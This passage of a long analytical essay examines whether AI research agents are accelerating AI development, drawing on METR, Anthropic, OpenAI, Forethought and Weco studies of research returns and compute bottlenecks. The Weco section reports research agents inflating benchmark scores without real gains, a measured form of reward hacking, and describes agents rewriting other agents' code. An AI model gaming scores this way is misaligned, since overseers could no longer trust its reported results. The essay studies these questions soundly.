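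### A dispute over the word "two"

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic published a risk report about its models as of July 15, 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that its research had sped up significantly because of AI, but put the gain at less than a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it granted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

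The number matters because Anthropic treats AI doubling its pace as an early warning that models may be ready to automate research. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

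Whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1 makes almost no difference to the pace of research, and no available method could tell the two apart. The rise in estimates during the year matters more for premise 1. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a document published with a new model in September. Part of the rise may come from better evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey whose sample, questions and framing METR considered too weak to reveal much about the risk.

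### A sudden drop in pretraining loss

OpenAI added evidence from a second company in November 2026, when it published its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity. If a model has a perplexity of two, its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options.

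OpenAI's record covers the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

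This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his article also publishes the company's own loss curve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example in which the later stage made a large difference. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

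Loss can also improve faster than ability. The Epoch index shows no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a short METR note of December 5, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use the additional text they can write while working on a problem. If so, a model might predict text much better without scoring much higher.

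OpenAI's loss may also have fallen quickly for reasons that have little to do with research agents. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the timing fits public information about the company. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it produced a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and used computing power that it could have used earlier. The steep stretch in the graph would then be delayed progress. gw does not claim to know this is true, but criticises METR's report for leaving out this explanation.

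The two explanations imply different results for 2027. If gw is right that the fall in loss came from a backlog, it should slow once OpenAI has used the backlog up. If research agents caused the fall, it should continue or steepen as the agents improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. His forecast does not establish that AI caused the 2026 drop.

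### Agents that rewrite their own code

In company-wide data, AI's contribution is hard to separate from everything else that changes at the same time. Researchers can isolate it in an experiment, but only on a small scale. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system built at the company Weco AI in which one research agent repeatedly improves another.

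The experiment changes only the harness, not the underlying AI models. The harness is the code around a model that determines what the model reads, what it tries next and how it checks its work. An inner agent works on research tasks, such as training a model to reach a higher score or improving an algorithm, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. An outer agent then reads the results, rewrites the inner agent's code and runs the new version on the same tasks. It keeps a rewrite only if the grade improves on data that the inner agent never sees. Because the budget is fixed, a better grade means more research for the same money.

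Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had built over two years. Two more runs produced improvements, with two and four accepted rewrites. One important change made the agent explore several approaches at once instead of always refining its best solution. Another gave it short summaries of earlier attempts, so it no longer had to reread its whole history at every step. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four other sets of tasks, including weather forecasting, which had played no part in the selection.

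The system rewarded high scores, so the improvement could have come from better cheating. To check, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents do a separate set of tasks, speeding up small programs that run on AI chips, and tested whether the gains held when those programs did real work. The starting agent raised its score without a matching real gain in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-built agent.

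This supports premise 1 for one part of research. Agents can find better ways to organise research agents, and the gains carry over to new tasks. Comparing eight days with two years is misleading, though, because the system drew on those two years of work from the first step. Its starting agent was a simplified version of an earlier Weco product, and the human-built agent did the rewriting.

The main run also gives no evidence that the process accelerates. Its accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no tendency to come faster over time. There was no reason to expect acceleration, because the human-built agent did all the rewriting, and each improved agent served only as the starting point for later rewrites.

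Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test". They put an agent discovered in the middle of the run in charge of rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were nearly identical, at 0.780 and 0.782. The discovered agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the human-built one in about 40, but they considered the result inconclusive with so few runs and could not afford enough more to settle it. An agent that does research better may not be better at designing agents, and the research feedback loop needs both. Whether each round of gains is big enough to make progress self-sustaining depends on research returns.

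### Why a faster developer may not have a growing lead

Together, these results make premise 1 probable for AI research in 2026, at least for engineering and for tasks with measurable results. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, and much of the evidence fits a speed-up of 1.3 times as well as a doubling. But premise 3 is about the gap between developers, and evidence that one developer has sped up doesn't show whether that gap has grown.

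If research agents speed up a leader and a follower equally on the same date, the leader's time lead shrinks, just as it does when both get better chips. A doubling at Anthropic would lengthen its lead only over rivals that sped up by less, and METR did not do the same kind of assessment at its rivals. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers may not mean that the others are accelerating more slowly, because both of METR's explanations for that figure concern the quality of the measurements.

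A developer may also speed up because it is catching up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models such as o1. In a separate analysis, it found a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (LessWrong, begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed an acceleration of about the same size only in late 2025.

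nostalgebraist suspects that the two companies went through the same change at different times, as each learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, METR's data record the arrival at Anthropic of a method that OpenAI had been using for a year. Anthropic's acceleration let it catch up with OpenAI and then move to the front, so at first it closed a gap. It would also be a mistake to multiply the two accelerations and conclude that the best models now improve four times as fast as in 2023.

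METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. But it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when Anthropic's break began. Both accounts could be partly right, with reinforcement learning starting the acceleration and research agents sustaining it. Outsiders can't work out how much each contributed because of the redactions.

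### Better ways to measure

Several of these researchers have proposed more reliable measures. METR advises companies to ask how much more valuable work has become, rather than how much faster it is, and to prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly to compare their predictions with their later reports. Kwa prefers total code output to coding speed, because output also reflects how people reallocate their time. He thinks companies need to measure output by more than lines of code, and adds that knowing how much time Anthropic's researchers now spend coding would refine his estimate. Lorica plans to track AI's share of the work that goes into new models, and whether people's ability to monitor these systems is improving.

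The ignition test is more relevant to the research feedback loop than any productivity survey because it measures whether a new agent is better than the old one at producing the next agent. A larger version, with enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance, would directly test premise 2 for harness design. The test would still need to be extended to model training, where each trial costs far more.

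Comparing developers requires a shared measure. Pachocki proposes loss, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him acknowledging that publishing it gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Pachocki also wants developers to adopt common limits on loss and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in limiting loss, including that developers could respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture.

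If two companies tested their models on the same unseen text, the gap between the dates on which each reached a given loss would show how far one was ahead of the other. Comparing these dates for a series of losses would show whether the lead was growing. OpenAI's published loss figures can't be used for this yet because they were measured on its own private code. The companies would also have to publish capability scores, because loss alone would miss gains like the one from GPT-4o to o3.

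## Do diminishing returns to research keep the speed-up from feeding on itself?

Research agents can make research faster without making it accelerate. Premise 2 requires acceleration, so each gain in AI must increase research output by more than the difficulty of finding the next gain increases. Progress then keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no staff or computing power. This is called self-sustaining acceleration. Premise 3 depends on the same balance, because compounding alone widens the capability gap between developers only when growth is faster than exponential.

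### Why research gets harder

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. According to Chan and colleagues, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required substantially more research labour over time. Extra researchers also tend to add less than the first ones did, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

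A field where ideas get harder to find can still improve exponentially as long as its workforce keeps growing. The American research workforce took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues expect that a fully automated AI workforce could grow by the same factor in months or years, just from software becoming more efficient at its current pace. So whether the speed-up can feed on itself depends on whether the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce.

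Eth and Davidson of Forethought illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two of them need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling is shorter than the last, even though research is still getting harder.

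### Research returns and the threshold of one

Research returns, written r, are the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software here means everything except the hardware: algorithms, training data, training methods and the code around a model.

If software quality is proportional to total effort raised to the power r, doubling the quality requires multiplying total effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Now suppose that agents do all the research, and that software twice as good provides twice as much research labour on the same chips. The workforce then doubles with each doubling of software, so

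time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This ratio is below one when r is above one, and progress accelerates. When r is below one, progress slows.

| Research returns (r) | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Time for five doublings if the first takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 296 days |
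| 1 | 2 times | the same | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 121 days |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 73 days |

Even if the speed-up can't sustain itself, it could produce a year of very fast progress. At r = 0.7, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last, but agents that start with a 30-day doubling would still complete five doublings in about ten months, making software 32 times as good. Eth and Davidson compare that gain to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems in recent years, which also benefited from more and better chips.

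### What the data say about r

Researchers can estimate r before agents take over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data Eth and Davidson found come from image recognition, where algorithmic efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

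These figures measure efficiency, so they leave out most of the new abilities that better software brings. They also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for both. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a developer whose stock of chips stays fixed, because researchers made the historical gains while computing power was growing quickly. Some of those gains may have come from running more experiments, and others from ideas that only work at a larger scale. The final range extends well below and above 1, and Eth and Davidson conclude only that self-sustaining acceleration is "at least decently likely".

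Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide. Two include values below 1, and one of those runs from 0.38 to 2.7. According to Chan and colleagues, growth in computing power probably made the estimates too high, while leaving out later stages of training may have made them too low. They also note that counting published authors is a crude measure of research effort, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

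From these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation if nothing else got in the way, so a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The calculation also depends on λ (lambda), which describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. When λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace of progress. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, so r determines whether progress accelerates and λ affects how quickly.

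The average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for λ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the duplicated work that Chan and colleagues describe elsewhere in the same paper. A later Forethought model uses 0.3, to allow for duplicated work and a fixed amount of experiment compute. With r still at about 1.4, lowering λ to 0.3 means each doubling takes 94% as long as the last instead of 76%, and the tenfold acceleration takes about six years instead of 17 months. At r = 1.2, the ratio rises from 89% to 97%. With λ this low, a developer could be past the threshold for a long time and hardly notice.

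### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Davidson and Thomas Houlden built that model for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulations begin when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable agents that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on, and the company never pauses to check whether its systems are safe.

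Software progress first jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. What happens next depends mainly on r, for which Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. They reach the median by adjusting Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
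| Developers improve models after pretraining too | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy ideas that came with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before agents can do all the research | 1.2 |

Each adjustment relies partly on judgment, and together they move the estimate by far more than 0.2, the gap between the final median of 1.2 and the threshold of 1. The median is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1.

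In the simulations, r also falls as software approaches the limit of what fixed hardware can do. Davidson and Houlden place that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers, which they consider their most uncertain input. For comparison, the largest historical gain they cite is a 100-fold improvement in training efficiency over three years.

They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means the overall progress made in a year at recent rates, from better software and more computing power combined. Three years of such progress separated GPT-2, which struggled to write coherently, from the first version of ChatGPT.

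The 60% also covers cases in which the loop does not sustain itself. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so eight years of software progress count as four years of overall progress. If the pace of software progress jumped eightfold and then stayed level for a year, that year would therefore contain more than three years of overall progress. In many of their simulations, most of the compression comes from the jump that follows full automation, and r determines whether progress then accelerates further.

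Such speeds may be possible even though a large training run can take months, because a developer can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. When Davidson and Houlden add this to their model, their results barely change. A version of the model in which automation arrives gradually raises the probability of ten years of progress in one from 18% to 32%, probably because it uses more favourable values for r and the distance to the limit. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

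### Is the loop strong enough already?

The threshold of r = 1 applies once agents do all the research. In 2026 they did only part of it, so a gain in software added less to research effort and the loop was weaker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also covers partial automation. It uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

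return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort raises efficiency again. If the second gain in efficiency is proportionally larger than the first, progress accelerates without outside help. The last step, the return to research, works like r, except that research effort now includes computing power as well as staff. Under the full-automation assumptions above, the proportional effects of the first two steps multiply to one, so progress accelerates if r > 1.

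Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the response of capability at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen with training compute. For the speed-up to feed on itself, the remaining term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

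Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to meet the condition. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey, or about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high. The estimate from Anthropic's code output suggested that AI made research as a whole only 1.8 times as fast, which would be a gain of less than 4% per point.

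On these figures, the loop was too weak to sustain itself over the period as a whole. But the gain per point could have risen towards the end without showing in an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think it is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The inputs are also uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole training process. If the tenfold estimate is right and the other inputs are unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the gain Anthropic's staff reported would exceed it. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for pretraining the largest models would raise the threshold to 18%. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because companies don't publish what they spend running research agents.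 OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill describe their paper's calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most useful new evidence would be a direct measurement of how much more research a company gets done when it switches to a slightly better model, because there is almost no data on the middle term of the condition.

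### Why amplification can be real but temporary

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Mikhail Burtsev defines a similar number for a single AI developer in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*:

reproduction number = recursive gain × share that survives the pipeline ÷ rate at which research hardens

The recursive gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Some of this gain is lost, for example when agents' ideas fail in testing or never make it into the next model. Hardening is how much productivity falls because the improvement has used up an easy opportunity. If the ratio of the remaining gain to hardening is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If it is below one, the effect fades.

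Suppose that moving 1% of the way towards the limit of its current methods makes a developer's research 6% more productive, that half of this gain survives, and that research becomes 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 6 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 1.5. Burtsev starts one simulation with these values, and the surviving share then rises as AI improves. The reproduction number climbs to about 2.1 a fifth of the way to the limit. After that, the growing difficulty of research lowers the number, which drops below one about two thirds of the way to the limit.

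The developer keeps everything it gained in the meantime. In this simulation, it gets halfway to the limit in 8.4 years, compared with 24 years without feedback, and 80% of the way in 11 years instead of 96. Feedback helps even when it never amplifies itself. With a recursive gain one twelfth as large, the reproduction number stays below one throughout, but the developer reaches the 80% mark 22 years sooner than without feedback. These times are illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the recursive gain, the surviving share or the rate of hardening.

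In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or chips speed up progress but don't change the reproduction number, because they also use up the easy ideas faster. Nor can they speed up the amplification without limit, because an improvement helps with further research only after the developer has built it into a new AI model, tested that model and started using it. If this takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.5, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most half every six months, however many agents the developer runs.

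Burtsev points out that the surviving share can be high even when people are heavily involved, provided they evaluate and integrate agents' work efficiently. A fully autonomous process can have a low share if most of its output fails evaluation. For a developer that wants to keep people in charge, this means human review weakens the loop only to the extent that it blocks or delays useful improvements.

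Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for a burst to end. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half of the computing power, and agents are good at improving only one of them. Even if agents reduce the computing power that part needs to zero, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models. Progress could surge while agents solve the first kind of problem, then stall when mostly the second kind is left. In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough that moves the limit outwards can start another burst.

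### Does friction use up the gains?

Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI models will become central to building their successors, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that the process loses efficiency as it grows, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that further progress gets harder as scientists learn more about intelligence.

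Lambert's main example is that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on test data, but a model with lower loss isn't always more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together without damaging what the model could already do. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1% to 3% of performance. He expects agents to level off at research because the range of possible ideas is too wide and the goal is too vague.

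The best reply is that a loop can lose much of its potential gain and still amplify itself. In the example with a reproduction number of 1.5, half of the potential gain disappears, and each improvement still leads to a larger one. Lambert would have to show that friction reduces the gain to less than the rate at which research gets harder, and his essay doesn't estimate either quantity. Chan and colleagues, who discuss similar objections, cite theoretical work in which hard-to-automate tasks don't stop an explosion if automation spreads quickly enough. That work assumes that AI improves hardware as well as software, so it only indirectly supports the case for a loop that runs on software alone.

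Some evidence since Lambert wrote in March 2026 also favours the reply. Chan and colleagues report that agents led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from 1% in March. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which fits poorly with linear progress, although the period is too short to show where the trend is heading.

Lambert's argument is stronger if the share of work wasted grows with the size of the effort. A feedback loop that would continue if agents always wasted half their output can stop if the waste rises from 50% today to 90% after a hundredfold expansion. Burtsev allows for this, since human review, experiments and secure computing facilities can become overloaded as agents produce more. Nobody has published measurements of how the waste changes with scale.

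A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. AI research offers similar feedback, since an agent can make a change and measure the result. Biology often requires slow and costly experiments, so AI's progress could speed up in AI research without speeding up in every other field.

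### Why experts disagree

The two sides may not agree soon, even with better data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held with AI companies, academics, officials and civil society groups. Participants agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

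Toner and colleagues describe four futures that participants had in mind, often without noticing that others had a different one. In the first, agents automate more and more of the research, each gain adds to the next, and progress explodes. In the second, agents automate just as much, but the extra research yields too little to keep improving AI, so progress fizzles out, as happens when r is below one. In the third, some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law. In the fourth, which they call the expanding pie, people keep discovering new kinds of work that agents can't yet do, so progress may be fast but people remain central.

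Each side can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When agents automate another task, optimists expect this to speed up automation of the remaining tasks, and sceptics reply that the easy tasks were always going to be automated first.

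Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly agents move from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting research strategy. If each step takes less time than the one before, that would be evidence for acceleration. If companies keep finding new work for human researchers, the expanding pie becomes more plausible. But the evidence on ideas and strategy may arrive only shortly before full automation, when a developer that had settled for good-enough agents would have little time to react.

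### What a temporary burst would do to a lead

A small lead can stay small even above the threshold. When agents do all the research and λ is 1, a developer's pace is proportional to its level raised to the power 2 − 1/r. The squared rule used earlier assumes that r is infinite, meaning that research never gets harder. Under that rule, a leader that started at level 1 ended up 12 times as capable as a follower that started at 0.9. At r = 3, the leader is 4.1 times as capable as the follower when it reaches level 100. At r = 1.2, it is only 1.25 times as capable, compared with 1.11 times at the start.

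A short, strong burst of progress can temporarily widen the gap between leader and follower. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, its pace triples for one year, and it then returns to its old pace. The follower has the same burst six months later. Measured in years of progress at the old pace, the gap grows from half a year to one and a half years during the first six months, stays there until the leader's burst ends, and shrinks back to half a year over the following six months. If the pace rises tenfold instead, the gap peaks at five years but still returns to half a year on the same date.

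In both cases, the gap is larger than normal for 18 months (the length of the burst plus the time lead), so the leader has that long to make its advantage permanent. If the burst uses up so many easy ideas that both developers later move at half their old pace, the gap ends up at a quarter of a year, smaller than before the burst.

A follower whose agents stay too weak to start a burst of their own makes one year of progress while the leader makes three, so it finishes two and a half years behind instead of six months. The gap then stays the same for as long as both move at the old pace and the follower copies nothing. If the follower later improves its agents enough to start the same burst, it makes up two of those years.

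## How far does limited computing power for experiments hold back better agents?

Agents need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not produce more chips. If chips are scarce enough, each improvement in a developer's agents speeds up its research by less than the one before, and the penalty for settling for good-enough agents shrinks. Most calculations of how fast research could go once agents do all of it leave out this limit and treat progress as depending only on how many agents there are and how good they are.

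### Why ideas wait for chips

To find out whether a change will improve a large network, researchers usually have to train one network with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 1,000 small experiments a day, and 1,000 agents that each produce one idea a day. If it runs ten times as many agents, they produce 10,000 ideas a day, and 9,000 of them have to wait. The extra agents can still speed up research, though by less than ten times, if they can pick out the most promising tenth of the ideas or design one experiment to answer two questions.

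Agents also need chips, so a developer that runs more of them on a fixed stock of hardware has less left for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model of automated research from October 2026, counts only the computing power that runs the agents. It notes that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves that problem to later work.

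Small experiments don't reliably ease the shortage, because their results often don't carry over to large models. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pretraining algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over five years, those gains compound to a factor of about 8 for small models and 98 for the largest. A researcher who tested these improvements only on small models would have missed most of their value for large ones.

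Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the training run is large enough to use them. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could then discover excellent algorithms and get nothing from them until it had more chips. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the pattern, which is that developers expected to have more computing power every year and so may have looked for ideas that suit large runs. Developers whose computing power stopped growing would have more reason to look for ideas that work at their current scale.

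### A ceiling on what agents can add

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on compute and labour, it is

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each quantity is a multiple of today's level, and better agents count as more labour. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When ρ is negative, limited compute caps output, however much labour the developer adds.

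If ρ = −0.4 and labour is ten times today's level, the labour term is 10 to the power −0.4, or about 0.4. The average of 1 and 0.4 is 0.7, and 0.7 to the power −2.5 is about 2.4, so research runs about 2.4 times as fast. A thousand times the labour makes it 4.9 times as fast. With unlimited labour, the labour term falls to zero, and research speed approaches a limit of 0.5 to the power −2.5, or about 5.7 times today's.

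Suppose a second developer has only ten times today's labour but three times today's compute. Its research runs 5.1 times as fast as today's, slightly faster than that of the developer with a thousand times the labour and no extra compute, even though its agents supply a hundredth as much labour.

| Exponent ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour | 10 times the labour, 3 times the compute |
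|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.6 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no ceiling | 5.5 |

At ρ = −0.2, the compute-rich developer progresses half as fast as the one with far better agents, and at ρ = 0, about a sixth as fast. So the value of strong agents depends heavily on the exponent ρ, which nobody has measured well.

Productivity figures from 2026 are not enough to determine how far limited computing power holds back better agents. If agents make researchers 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimated for Anthropic, research speeds up 1.5 times at ρ = −0.4 and 1.6 times at ρ = 0. The two values of ρ give clearly different results only when agents do many times more research than people do now.

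### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used what AI companies bought to try to infer how replaceable compute is. They collected 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, covering staff, wages, computing power and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers will buy much more of it when chips get cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu express the strength of this response as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). There is a ceiling if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is above 1. The exponent of −0.4 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.71.

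Their first specification counts all the computing power a company uses for research and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they simulate errors in the underlying data. Their second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models and gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the simulated errors. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

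The estimates support opposite conclusions because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, companies put a growing share of their money into compute, which is consistent with compute replacing researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of shifting the money to staff, as we would expect if the experiments were indispensable.

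With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 330 times as fast under the first estimate and no faster under the second.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments each company could run never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

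The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, it fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and would imply a ceiling, though one more than 300 times today's pace. They also note that adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first specification were correct. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

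The elasticity also affects how high research returns must be for progress to keep accelerating on its own. If compute and labour substitute easily, the usual threshold of r = 1 applies. At an elasticity of exactly 1 and with equal weights, returns measured while both inputs grow together must exceed 2, because agents add labour but not compute. Below 1, fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration unless discoveries make later discoveries so much easier that even a fixed human staff would produce explosive progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this exception fairly implausible.

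### Davidson's replies

The exponent of −0.4 is an estimate for American manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI suggested it as a guide to AI research because no good estimate for AI existed. Davidson disputes this use in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economic estimates of the exponent range from −1.2 to −0.15 and mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more factory workers, whereas research agents could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

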